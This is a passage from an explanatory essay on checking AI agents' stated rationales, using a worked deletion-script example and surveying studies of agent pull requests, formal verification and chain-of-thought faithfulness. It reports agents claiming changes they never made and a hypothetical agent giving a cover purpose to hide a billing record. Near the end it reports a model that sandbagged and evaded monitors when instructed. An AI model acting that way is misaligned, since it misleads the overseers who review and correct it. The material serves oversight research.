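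These counts are uncertain because the smaller labelled set contains 893 mismatches, more than the method flagged in the whole scan, and an appendix derives the 69 and 475 from that set rather than from the scan. Careless proposals still far outnumber malicious ones in both accounts. A mismatch in an agent's rationale is likewise weak evidence of deceit on its own, although careless proposals make malicious ones harder to notice.

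An earlier study found mismatches almost everywhere. Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying the DAO Governance Process*, examined 25,051 proposals from several blockchains. A small language model picked out the sentences about the code, and a grammatical analysis extracted the action, its target and its details from each. The researchers then looked for mismatches in both directions. They classed only 2,536 proposals as consistent, about a tenth. In 16,497 cases they found no text about what the code did, and in 2,651 they found a described operation but no code for it. (Their abstract puts the inconsistent share at over 60%, which is closer to the proposals with no text about the code.)

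Much of the difference between the two studies probably comes from strictness. Ma and colleagues required the description to mention every function and every parameter, so a proposer could fail by leaving out one number. Cai and colleagues accepted whatever a reader could infer. The stricter method also recognised all 13 known attacks it was tested on, but a method that failed nine proposals in ten at random would do the same about a quarter of the time.

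The graded standard in the newer study suits a reviewer better than requiring an agent to mention every detail of a script, which would just repeat the code in English. "Clears the cache" is enough to support deleting temporary files that the system will recreate, but an agent proposing to delete audit logs permanently should have to name them.

### Pull requests by AI agents

Programmers now receive many descriptions written by AI agents. On GitHub, a coding agent can submit a pull request, which contains a set of changes to a project and a description of them, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) studied 23,247 pull requests by five agents and rated the descriptions of 406 (1.7%) as strongly inconsistent with the code.

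They couldn't read so many by hand, so they calculated a score from three signals, each between 0 and 1:

```
s = 0.3 × s_s  +  0.4 × s_f  +  0.3 × s_t
```

The signal s_s measures whether the length of the description suits the amount of changed code, and s_f measures whether the changes include the types of file the description mentions, such as tests. The signal s_t measures whether the wording suits the type of task, such as fixing a bug. Any pull request that scores below 0.61 counts as strongly inconsistent.

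Suppose an agent writes that it has added tests, but no test file has changed. If s_f falls to 0, the total can't exceed 0.60, so the score flags the pull request whatever the other signals are. But if the agent changes the right sort of file and uses the right vocabulary, so that s_f and s_t are both 1, the total is at least 0.70 and the pull request passes however false the rest of its description is. Neither error in the specimen rationale would lower the score, since both concern what a sentence means rather than these surface features.

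Gong and colleagues compared the score with their own reading of 600 pull requests. Its precision was 0.742 and its recall 0.548, so it missed almost half of the clearly inaccurate descriptions. If those rates held for the whole collection, the real number would be about 406 × 0.742 / 0.548 ≈ 550, or 2.4%. They may not, because the researchers deliberately drew the 600 from across the range of scores and used their labels to choose the threshold. They also counted partly inaccurate descriptions as accurate for this purpose. So more than 1.7% of descriptions probably contain some error, though the study can't show how many.

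Two of the researchers classified 432 descriptions that they had judged partly or wholly inaccurate. In 45.4% of them the agent claimed changes that it hadn't made, about twice the share in which it left out significant changes (22.0%). Another 18.8% were unfinished or boilerplate text. The sample may exaggerate that twofold difference, since many of the descriptions came from a search with the score, which is particularly good at detecting claims to have changed files that the agent didn't touch.

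The maintainers accepted 28.3% of the strongly inconsistent pull requests and 80.0% of the rest. One agent accounts for much of this gap, so the gap alone doesn't show that inaccurate descriptions put reviewers off. GitHub Copilot wrote 234 of the 406 inconsistent pull requests, and maintainers accepted only 3.4% of those. Without Copilot's pull requests, the acceptance rates are about 62% and 82%.

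Nearly three quarters of Copilot's classified errors were changes it claimed but hadn't made. The researchers also advise reviewers to check that a pull request isn't empty and to watch for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Many of these agents had probably announced work they never finished, which would have left the maintainers nothing to accept. Inconsistency was still associated with lower acceptance after the researchers controlled for the agent, the task and the size of the change, but the study is observational and can't establish the cause.

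Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, reached a more favourable result. They compared 24,014 pull requests by agents with 5,081 by people and found that the agents' descriptions matched the code at least as well. But they included only merged pull requests, which leaves out many of the worst. They also measured similarity using shared words and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. On one embedding measure, the median was 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for people.

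Such measures show whether two texts are about the same subject, but a false description is usually about the right subject. "Deletes customer exports" would be close in meaning to a command that deletes files under `/srv/exports`, whether or not those files include the audit logs. When Gong and colleagues tried an embedding model as a detector, only 8.3% of the descriptions it flagged were clearly inaccurate.

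### Which false statements models notice

Since people rarely label natural errors, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeFuse-CommitEval*, created false descriptions on purpose. They took commits from Apache software projects and had a language model change each message in one of seven ways, such as naming the wrong file or adding a change that nobody had made. After filtering out the failures, they had 19,967 false messages and 32,160 true ones. They then asked six openly available models whether each message was consistent with the code change. The three most accurate models detected these shares of the false messages:

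| Error in the message | gpt-oss-20B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| adds a change that nobody made | 96% | 84% | 94% |
| names the wrong file | 90% | 79% | 91% |
| names the wrong component | 88% | 77% | 92% |
| names the wrong function | 83% | 66% | 82% |
| leaves out a significant change | 81% | 73% | 85% |
| gives the wrong operation, such as "add" for "remove" | 75% | 74% | 82% |
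| gives the wrong purpose | 52% | 50% | 67% |

All three models detected invented changes more often than missing ones, which is another reason for a reviewer to spend more time on the list of effects than on the list of claims.

The study's two headline figures appear to be swapped. Zhang and colleagues report that the six models caught 85.95% of the false messages on average and recognised 63.8% of the true ones. But gpt-oss-20B's detection rates, weighted by the number of messages of each type, average 79.9%, which is exactly the figure the paper gives for that model's recognition of true messages. If the figures are swapped, the models caught 63.8% of the false messages, and the benchmark is considerably harder than the summary suggests. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better at most of these tasks.

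Comparing a message with the code doesn't always reveal a wrong purpose. In one example, a programmer had removed a debugging line because it could cause a bug that made a function report zero bytes written. In the false version of the message, the reason was to improve monitoring. gpt-oss-20B judged this version consistent under every prompt the researchers tried, because it described the code change correctly. To catch the error, the model would have needed the bug report or an explanation from the programmer.

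### An accurate account of the wrong script

Suppose the agent learns about the two errors in its rationale and corrects only the prose. It now writes that the script deletes 11,600 customer exports and 800 audit logs and keeps no list of them. The rationale is accurate, because it describes every effect of the script and every claim it makes about the script matches an operation.

The reviewer should still reject the script if the company has to keep its audit logs for seven years, if the archive copies don't exist, or if the access times are wrong. Comparing the rationale with the script would reveal none of these problems, because the command would delete exactly the files the agent listed and disk use would fall to 74%, as predicted.

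## Checking that the script would achieve its stated purpose

Even when a plan is described accurately, the reviewer has to check its adequacy, that is, whether it would work. In Jackson and Zave's terms, the facts about the world (W) and the behaviour (S) must together entail the purpose (R). The deletion script is short enough for her to write out all three and check the entailment by hand.

### Deriving the purpose

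The agent stated purpose A, disk use below 80%. It also promised archive copies, and the operator evidently wants people to keep the files they are working with, so R needs three conditions:

```
R   After the run:
    - the volume is less than 80% full
    - every deleted file still has a copy in the archive
    - every file opened in the last 90 days is still on the server

S   The command deletes every regular file under /srv/exports whose
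    recorded last access is at least 91 days old, and no other file.

W   - The matching files take up 1.7 TB of the 9.1 TB in use on the volume.
    - Deleting a file frees its space.
    - Other programs write less than 0.6 TB to the volume during the run.
    - The recorded access times are right to within a day.
    - Every matching file has a copy in the archive.
```

The volume starts with 9.1 TB, loses 1.7 TB and gains less than 0.6 TB:

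```
use after the run  <  9.1 − 1.7 + 0.6  =  8.0 TB  =  80% of 10 TB
```

If somebody opened a file in the last 90 days, its recorded access is less than 91 days old even if the record lags by a day, so the command leaves it alone. The condition about the archive follows directly from the last assumption. R therefore follows from W and S.

Next, the reviewer drops one assumption at a time, keeps the others, and looks for a situation in which R fails:

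| Assumption dropped | How it might be false | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The matching files are on this volume | half of the 1.7 TB is on another disk mounted under `/srv/exports` | 8.25 TB stays in use, or 82.5% |
| Deleting a file frees its space | the file system keeps snapshots that still contain the old data | disk use stays at 91% |
| Little new data arrives | the nightly exports start early and write 0.7 TB | 8.1 TB is in use, or 81% |
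| The access times are right | the volume has the `noatime` option | people lose files they opened this morning |
| Every file has a copy | the archive job failed one night | the company loses data for good |

The plan needs all five. It has a margin of 0.6 TB on disk space but none on the archive, where one missing copy would defeat its purpose.

R still follows without the agent's statement that the cheaper storage server has only 0.9 TB free. That fact explains why the agent rejected an alternative, so it belongs in the rationale, but the reviewer doesn't need it to show that this plan works.

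The derivation covers only the conditions somebody has put into R. If the company has to keep its audit logs on this server for seven years, R needs a fourth condition, and a command that deletes 800 recent logs violates it, whatever we assume about archive copies. The reviewer won't find that duty in the derivation, so she has to ask someone who knows what the company must keep.

### Testing the assumptions first

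So far the reviewer knows only that the plan works if W is true. The script can test some of W before it deletes anything. Suppose the archive is at `/archive` and uses the same directory names as the server:

```
cd /srv/exports || exit 1

# Does Linux keep access times for this volume?
findmnt -no OPTIONS -T . | grep -qw relatime || exit 1

# How many matching files have no archive copy?
missing=$(find . -type f -atime +90 ! -exec test -e /archive/{} \; -print | wc -l)
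[ "$missing" -eq 0 ] || { echo "$missing files without a copy"; exit 1; }

find . -type f -atime +90 -delete

# Is the volume less than 80% full?
[ "$(percent_used)" -lt 80 ]
```

The first test stops the script unless the volume uses `relatime`, the normal Linux setting. The second stops it unless every file has a copy. The last line turns the main purpose into a postcondition, using the earlier `percent_used` function to read the figure from `df`.

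For a trial run, the reviewer removes the line with `-delete` and runs the rest. The script stops at the second test and prints "310 files without a copy".

The plan fails, although the agent's corrected rationale describes the script accurately. The rationale's false sentence is about archive copies, so comparing the rationale with the script would not have exposed the error. The reviewer could easily have missed it when checking by hand too. The 310 files are 2.5% of the total, so if she had looked up ten files at random, she would have had a 78% chance of finding a copy of every one.

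The agent can repair this part of the plan by moving the test into the deleting command:

```
find . -type f -atime +90 -exec test -e /archive/{} \; -delete
```

`find` now deletes a file only if the archive has a file with the same path. It deletes 12,090 files and leaves the 310 that have no match. If those 310 are of average size, they take up about 0.04 TB, and disk use still falls to 74%. The agent then has to correct the number of files in its rationale.

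Tests like these can pass even when the assumptions they check are false. `findmnt` reports only how Linux mounts the volume now. If an administrator changed the setting from `noatime` last week, most of the access times are still wrong. The archive test only checks for a file with the right name, so an empty copy would pass. Comparing the contents would be safer, but reading the originals would reset the access times that the command relies on. The agent would have to compare sizes instead, or read the originals from a snapshot.

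A trial run also can't show whether deleting a file frees its space. Checking the postcondition would show this, but only after the script has deleted the files. To find out sooner, the operator could delete one large archived file and see whether the figure from `df` falls.

Lahiri distinguishes three ways to check a program against a specification. Tests run it on a limited number of inputs. Runtime checks, like those in the script above, examine every real run but detect an error only when it occurs. A proof covers all possible inputs. For the deletion script, a proof could show that the command never deletes a file without a copy in the archive, whatever is on the disk. It couldn't show that 12,400 copies are in the archive today, because that isn't a property of the program.

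### From tests to full specifications

The general task is to translate what a user informally wants into statements that a machine can check, which Lahiri calls *intent formalization*. These statements range from partial to complete. A test gives the right output for one input. A code contract, such as a postcondition, applies to every run, and the computer checks it as the program runs. A logical contract, in a language such as Dafny, can also cover infinitely many cases, and a tool called a verifier tries to prove it in advance. The most complete statements are specifications in a specialised language, from which a tool can generate the program. A system called 3DGen has produced code this way for reading 20 standard network formats, starting from the prose of the published standards.

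The request to remove duplicates is ambiguous. A single test that expects 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 to become 1, 3, 4 settles which reading the user meant, but a program that always returned 1, 3, 4 would pass it. Lahiri's postcondition covers every list. It requires that everything in the result occur exactly once in the original list, and that everything occurring exactly once in the original list be in the result. Without the second requirement, an empty result would pass.

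A good specification is *sound*, meaning it accepts correct behaviour, and *complete*, meaning it rejects incorrect behaviour. Lahiri's method estimates both properties from tests, before anyone has written the program. A specification is sound on a set of tests if it accepts every correct output. To measure completeness, a tool replaces the correct outputs with wrong ones and calculates the fraction that the specification rejects.

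The specification for finding the elements that two lists share shows how this works. It originally had two clauses: everything in the result is in both lists, and nothing in the result occurs twice. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the right answer is 2, 3. Here are that answer and four wrong ones:

| Output | Correct? | Original specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | yes | accepts | accepts |
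| 2, 3, 4 | no | rejects | rejects |
| 2, 2, 3 | no | rejects | rejects |
| 2 | no | accepts | rejects |
| (empty) | no | accepts | rejects |

The original is sound on this test but rejects only two of the four wrong outputs, so its completeness is 50%. The correction replaces "if" with "if and only if":

```
original:    x in result  ==>   x in a  and  x in b
corrected:   x in result  <==>  x in a  and  x in b
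```

Expert reviewers had labelled the original "strong". Across the whole evaluation, the automatic method found three specifications with wrong labels and two that were inconsistent because of copying errors. The human labellers had missed all five.

The reviewer can measure the deletion script's postcondition in the same way. Suppose there are four faulty scripts: one empties the whole volume, one deletes the files people are using instead of the old ones, one deletes files that have no copy, and one deletes too little. The condition "less than 80% full" rejects only the last, so its completeness is 25%. The three conditions in R together reject all four. If R required exactly 12,400 files to disappear, it would be too strict, and therefore unsound, because it would reject the repaired script, which rightly leaves 310 of them alone.

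The measurement depends on the choice of wrong outcomes, and Lahiri advises choosing mistakes that people and AI systems really make. Such checks also seem useful in training. In *ATLAS* (2025), a small model trained on automatically produced Dafny programs solved 65.8% of a set of programming tasks within five tries, compared with 58.4% without the soundness and completeness checks on its training material.

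### Asking the user about examples

A tool can measure a specification only against examples that somebody has judged correct or incorrect. The system TiCoder gets these judgements by asking the user. It has a language model write several candidate programs and several tests, runs every test on every candidate, and asks the user whether the most informative test is correct. It then discards the candidates that conflict with the answer.

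A test is most informative when it splits the candidates evenly:

```
score(test) = min(passes, failures) / max(passes, failures)
```

Suppose the candidates are five deletion scripts, three of which select files by last access and two by creation date. One possible TiCoder question is whether the script should delete a 200-day-old file that nobody has ever opened. All five scripts would delete it, so the question scores 0. If the file in the question was instead opened last week, the scripts split three to two and the question scores 2/3. An operator who answers that this file should stay rules out the two scripts that use creation date. Her answer also strongly suggests that her purpose isn't B, the 90-day limit on personal data.

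Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, tested this with 15 people, who each did three short Python tasks. Every task began with five candidate programs written by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already old at the time. Only one program was correct, and participants had to say which one, if any, was right. With no help, they answered correctly 40% of the time. When they first judged two tests as right or wrong, this rose to 84%, and they reported less mental effort. When they had to supply the expected outputs themselves, the figure was 64%, not significantly better than with no help.

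The study was small and used only small tasks. Lahiri, who worked on it, describes the participants as professional developers, but the published list shows six from industry and nine from universities. Since TiCoder had also removed one or two wrong candidates before the participants chose, some of the improvement comes from having fewer programs to read.

One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list that should start at 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw the test with this answer agreed with it, but when the researchers hid the answer, half the participants wrote 3. Some of those who agreed may therefore have just accepted the answer they were shown, and Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might not have noticed if the test had wrongly given 3. When a user replies mistakenly, TiCoder throws away every correct program.

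The researchers also simulated the user with a program that always answered correctly. After at most five questions, the share of tasks on which a model's first-choice program was correct rose by about 46 percentage points on average. They treat this gain as an upper limit for real users. An earlier paper, *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), found that a simulated user needed to judge fewer than two tests on average before TiCoder proposed a correct one.

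### Rebuilding one text from another

An organisation with thousands of scripts can't question a user about each. Sun, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Clover*, proposed checking three texts against each other instead: the code, a description in English (the docstring), and formal annotations that state what must be true before and after the code runs. If the texts agree, a tool accepts the program. There are six checks, one in each direction between each pair:

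| From | To | Check |
|---|---|---|
| code | annotations | a verifier proves that the code satisfies the annotations |
| annotations | code | a model writes new code, and both versions must give the same outputs on five inputs |
| docstring | code | the same, starting from the docstring |
| docstring | annotations | a model writes new annotations, and the verifier proves that they are equivalent to the old |
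| annotations | docstring | a model writes a new docstring, and a model judges whether the two mean the same |
| code | docstring | the same, starting from the code |

Rebuilding a function from its annotations exposes information missing from them. For example, if a function finds the largest number in a list but its annotations specify only that the result is in the list, a model working from the annotations alone may write code that returns the first number. That code's outputs would differ from the original's.

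Sun and colleagues tested Clover with GPT-4 on 60 correct, textbook-sized Dafny programs. With up to ten attempts at each check, Clover accepted 52 of them (87%). It accepted none of the 240 versions into which the researchers had deliberately introduced errors. It also rejected nine programs from an existing collection, six of which turned out to be faulty. In five of those six, the description contradicted the preconditions.

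The comparison of docstrings was the weakest part. GPT-4 often accepted two descriptions as equivalent when one left something out, as long as they didn't contradict each other. Clover caught such cases because the other checks were stricter. The spoiled programs did not cover the important case in which all three texts are wrong in the same way. If a company wants old files removed and the agent writes a script, a postcondition and a description that all go by last access, the three texts agree even if the company meant something else by "old".

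Clover also requires each text to determine a single output for every input. The part of a rationale that describes the script could meet this requirement, but the purpose can't. "Bring disk use below 80%" allows thousands of different deletions, so a model given only this sentence would probably write a different script even if nothing was wrong with the first. Rebuilding therefore tests whether a rationale is accurate, but the reviewer still has to derive the purpose.

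### What later systems can prove

Clover's results are for 2023 models, and models have since become much better at writing proofs. On DafnyBench, a set of 782 programs stripped of the hints that the verifier needs, the best result in the original 2024 study was about 68%. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), the best single model reached 89%. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reached 92.7% by returning the verifier's error messages to the model for up to 20 attempts. But DafnyBench supplies both the program and its specification. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) points out that it measures local repairs to a proof, not whether a model can repair a specification.

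Breen and colleagues also gave their system 250 competition problems, each with a specification but no program. It produced a verified program for 56.4% of them, compared with 11.6% for a single attempt by GPT-5.5. To keep the model from making the task easier, the system rejected any attempt that weakened the specification or told the verifier to assume a fact without proof.

When the researchers ran the verified programs for the easy and medium problems on the competition's own tests, only 38 of 127 passed. The other 89 all ran out of time or memory rather than giving wrong answers, partly because Dafny's translation into Python is slow and partly because the specifications didn't include a speed requirement. These programs met their formal specifications but still failed to do the job people wanted them for.

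A report that a program is "verified" may mean even less than this. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to repeat an earlier method for producing Python programs through Dafny. On a standard set of 164 problems, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% had no postcondition. The verifier had proved that these programs were well formed and would finish, but nobody had stated what they should compute. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a separately written specification. Some others had a useful postcondition of their own, so the share worth proving was higher than 1.9%, but it can't have been more than the 5.3% that had any postcondition.

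In their own system, Vempaty and colleagues required every program to have a postcondition tied to a specification. Even then, 11% to 15% of the verified programs failed hidden tests. The most likely explanation is that the specifications didn't match what the problems required, though faults in the tests or the translation could have the same effect. In an end-to-end test on 687 competition problems, the system succeeded 7.8% of the time, compared with 5.5% for the best earlier published result, by GPT-5.5.

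### A verifier for administration scripts

All of these programs compute an answer from their inputs and change nothing else on the computer. Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, studied scripts much more like the deletion command. Their system, Astrogator, checks programs in Ansible, a language that administrators use to install software and manage files on many servers at once.

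The user's request first becomes a formal query, in a language that resembles English but has an exact meaning. For example, `delete the directory` and `delete the contents of the directory` would become different queries. Only the user can confirm that the query matches what she wants. Astrogator then works out how the script would change the servers and compares this with the query. It allows the script to do things that aren't in the query and to rely on facts that aren't in it, such as the existence of a user account, and it lists these for the user to approve.

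The researchers had six language models write 1,260 scripts for 21 tasks and ran them on test servers to see which worked. Astrogator accepted 83% of the 334 correct scripts and rejected 92% of the 926 incorrect ones. Of the 70 incorrect scripts it accepted, 61 would have worked if some further assumption had been true of the test servers. Five of them, for instance, created a directory and made its owner a user who didn't exist.

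These are the same kind of failure as the 310 missing copies. Astrogator had shown that the script would satisfy the query under certain assumptions, which were false. Since the experiment had no user to read the list of assumptions, the researchers let Astrogator accept every script that satisfied the query. A real user might have noticed some of the problems, but only if she knew which accounts existed on the server.

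### Can a formal specification replace the prose?

A written explanation may add little when a model has to satisfy a precise, fixed specification that a machine can check. *A benchmark for vericoding* offers some support for this. It tested nine models on 157 Dafny tasks, giving them a formal specification with or without a description in English. The description lowered the success rate of six models and raised that of three. GPT-5 solved 76% of the tasks without it and 69% with it.

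The postcondition is less helpful when a reviewer has to decide whether the specification is the right one. "Less than 80% full" is more exact than "free up some space", but it leaves out why anyone wants the space. Suppose disk use ends at 81% because some exports arrived during the run. An agent that knows only the postcondition will conclude that it has failed and may start deleting newer files. If it also knows that the space is for the nightly exports, which need half a terabyte, it can see that the 1.9 TB now free is plenty.

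Somebody also has to confirm the specification. When Breen and colleagues prepared their 250 problems, a review by a language model led them to correct the meaning of 14 specifications, and they had the original English problem statements to compare them with. Without a statement in words, the only thing to check a specification against would be the memory of whoever made the request. That person may also be unable to read the formal version. Experienced programmers did no better than chance at spotting incorrect assertions in Kaufman and Murali's experiment, and Councilman and colleagues made their query language resemble English for this reason.

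Defenders of formal specifications can rightly reply that a checkable statement exposes a disagreement early, while a vague sentence may hide it until the damage is done. The condition "The number of files without an archive copy is zero" stopped this script, whereas a reassuring sentence like "The data will remain available" can't stop any script. Asking about one 200-day-old file might reveal in a few seconds that the operator and the agent had different purposes in mind, even if both had approved the words "clean up old exports".

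But somebody has to think of the right question. TiCoder finds its questions by looking for candidate programs that behave differently, so it won't ask about a mistake that every candidate makes. One of Astrogator's tasks was to copy a file from one place to another. The researchers meant both places to be on the remote server, but the models wrote scripts that fetched the file from the administrator's own machine, which is Ansible's default. None of the 60 scripts was correct, and Astrogator accepted 49 of them. To catch this mistake, a reviewer would have needed to know which file the user wanted, and why.

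## When the stated reason may not be the real one

Suppose the agent has fixed both the script and the rationale. The script now leaves the audit logs alone, deletes only exports that have an archive copy, and lists what it deletes. Disk use still falls below 80%, and the rationale describes all of this correctly. But one of the old billing files shows that the agent overcharged forty customers in the spring, and the script deletes it along with thousands of others. A copy remains in the archive, but the finance team is much less likely to come across it there.

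The agent may not have known the file was there, or it may have proposed the deletion because of that file and written about disk space because the operator would approve of that. The script and the rationale could be identical in both cases. The plan is accurate and adequate either way, but the rationale is sincere only if the stated purpose is what led the agent to write the script. Neither of the earlier checks tests this. Similarly, Anscombe's man at the pump could truthfully have said that he was replenishing the house's water supply.

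### Mistakes, afterthoughts and covers

A sincere rationale can still be false. When the agent wrote its first script, it may have believed that every file had an archive copy, although 310 did not. After an honest mistake like this, the reviewer would probably find the same false belief in the agent's earlier notes. Once she corrects the belief, the agent changes the plan, because the plan depended on that belief.

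A reason can also be an afterthought. The agent might have written the usual clean-up command out of habit and thought of moving the files only when it had to list the alternatives it had rejected. It might then have checked the cheaper server and found only 0.9 TB free. The lack of space is real and a good reason not to move the files, but it played no part in the agent's choice. The reviewer would see a reason that fits the script but appears nowhere in the agent's work before the script. If she replies that somebody has since enlarged the server, the agent may well keep the script and offer a different reason.

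With a deliberate cover, the agent states a purpose other than its real one to get approval. The reviewer may see nothing unusual, since a good cover is consistent with the script. Her best chance of detecting it is to suggest a change that barely affects the stated purpose. If she leaves out the spring billing files, disk use still falls below 80%, so an agent that only wants to free space has little reason to object. An objection wouldn't prove much, though, because the agent might only want to keep the script simple.

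### What models leave out of their reasoning

Reasoning models write a chain of thought, a long working text, before they answer. A reviewer with access to this text could check it for the stated purpose. That helps only if the chain of thought is faithful, meaning it reflects what actually drove the answer.

Researchers can test this by planting an influence and checking whether the model's stated reasoning mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that, in their results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When further training led models to exploit such hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

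Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints that pointed to the same wrong answer. If a model switched to that answer, Young counted it as influenced, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether its reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. Five of the hints were pieces of text:

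| What the hint told the model | Influenced answers | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A tag in the question gives this as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Somebody got this answer by breaking into the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

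(The sixth hint put the wrong answer first in the list. It influenced few answers, and Young left it out of this comparison.)

The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the influenced cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not clearly more faithful. The figures depend heavily on the method. A second way of judging the same cases gave 82.6%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its score in the earlier study. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments, and the model may have changed between the studies. Some models will also have switched to the hinted answer by chance. Still, both studies found that models often leave out something that changed their answer.

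If agents that write code plans behave like the models in the table, they may be least likely to mention ordinary social influences, such as having proposed the same command last week or knowing that the operator prefers it.

A rationale is also closer to a model's final answer than to its chain of thought, and the answers mentioned the hint much less often. A keyword search found mentions of it in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. Young suggests that the models suppress what they have recognised. But the prompts only told them to select one option, so some may have left out the hint because nobody asked them to explain their choice. A reviewer who asks for a rationale might therefore get a fuller account.

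### Two good arguments for opposite conclusions

Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of ordinary questions instead. One pair asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. The right answers are no and yes. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the first question correctly 198 times out of 200, and in the published example its reasoning compared the two hemispheres. But it answered "no" to the second question 126 times out of 200. In the published example of that answer, its reasoning was that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

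Each argument looks reasonable until someone compares the two. Arcuschin and colleagues tested 15 models on 4,834 such pairs, with ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model did much worse on one of the two questions and the errors matched its general lean towards "yes" or "no" on questions of that kind. Every model had at least one unfaithful pair. The rate was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a low limit on thinking.

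The wording of a question might also change which facts a model recalls, and this would produce similar contradictions without any rationalising. Arcuschin and colleagues consider this less likely, partly because they could detect some of the bias inside a model before it began to reason. They also point out that consistent answers don't prove faithfulness, since a model can be consistent for a reason it never states.

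An operator could use this method by asking the agent in one session whether deleting the old exports is better than moving them, and in another whether moving them is better than deleting them. If it answers "yes" both times, with a good argument each time, she has learned that its arguments don't determine its conclusions. This use is only a suggestion, because all of these experiments used questions with short answers. Xu and colleagues describe measuring faithfulness for complex code as an open problem.

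*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls reasoning "post-hoc" if the model had settled on its answer before writing the reasoning. One test is to cut the reasoning off after each sentence and ask for the answer. Once the answer stops changing, the rest of the text probably came after the decision. But *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), which used this test, warns that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful and that other reasoning can be unfaithful. Someone who decides at once to delete old files may still give the real reason afterwards. So a reviewer can't tell whether a rationale is sincere by checking whether the agent wrote it before or after the script.

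Apt wording is also a poor guide to whether a stated reason is the real one. In one example from *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), a model described its chosen option as "elegantly connecting the hidden variables", although nothing in the question connected them. The study also compared a score for the concepts in a piece of reasoning with the reasoning's effect on the answer. In a small model, Gemma-2-2B, reasoning with a high concept score had an above-median effect in 52% to 56% of cases, depending on the test, compared with 44% to 48% for reasoning with a low score.

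### GPT-6 Astra

Most of these models are small or more than a year old. The newest evidence from a leading developer is OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI found Astra less *monitorable* than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well a model's chain of thought reveals misbehaviour. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. According to the news site Forkast, a score for this control rose from 16.1% to 60.9%.

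When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform undetected, and it escaped the company's internal monitors on some sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden inside ordinary-looking reasoning. The company stresses that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. But the system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, also reports a decrease in monitorability on the standard evaluations, which include conditions without pressure to evade monitoring.

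OpenAI also considers Astra better behaved than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But if the monitors relied partly on the chain of thought, some of the drop could come from Astra's reasoning revealing less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

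OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought. Several outside experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about its successors. They feared that other companies would extend its design, a looped Transformer, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps at all. An agent's chain of thought may therefore become less useful to reviewers who depend on it to confirm the agent's rationale.

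### Why sincerity might not matter

Drexler's open agency model provides a strong argument that the reviewer doesn't need to know the agent's real purpose. He contrasts two pictures of advanced AI. In the first, a single agent has its own goals, plans in private and carries out its own plans, so people have to worry about what those goals really are. In the second, people state the goal in a prompt, several models propose plans, independent critics compare them, and other systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps while monitors watch the results.

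In the second picture, a plan is a document outside the system that produced it. Suppose two agents submit the same deletion script, one to free disk space and the other to get rid of the billing file. In both cases the executor runs the same commands and deletes the same files. A planner's hidden purpose has no further effect once somebody else runs the script. The reviewer only has to decide whether deleting those files suits the company's purpose, which she can learn from the operator. Drexler expects a plan to come with a clear description, and calls poorly explained plans "good candidates for rejection". But the explanation is meant to help people judge the plan, and it can do that even if the planner doesn't believe it.

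Asking for several plans also helps when a planner has a hidden reason for its proposal. Many different deletions would bring disk use below 80%, and a reviewer who sees only one can't tell why the agent chose it. If three other models all propose deleting sales files first and this agent starts with the billing files, she knows to ask about that difference.

In *Role Architectures*, Drexler argues that people could use such an arrangement even with models that usually do roughly what people want but occasionally make serious mistakes. For this to work, he says, the stakes of any single proposal must be limited, and people must be able to review and revise a plan as it goes along.

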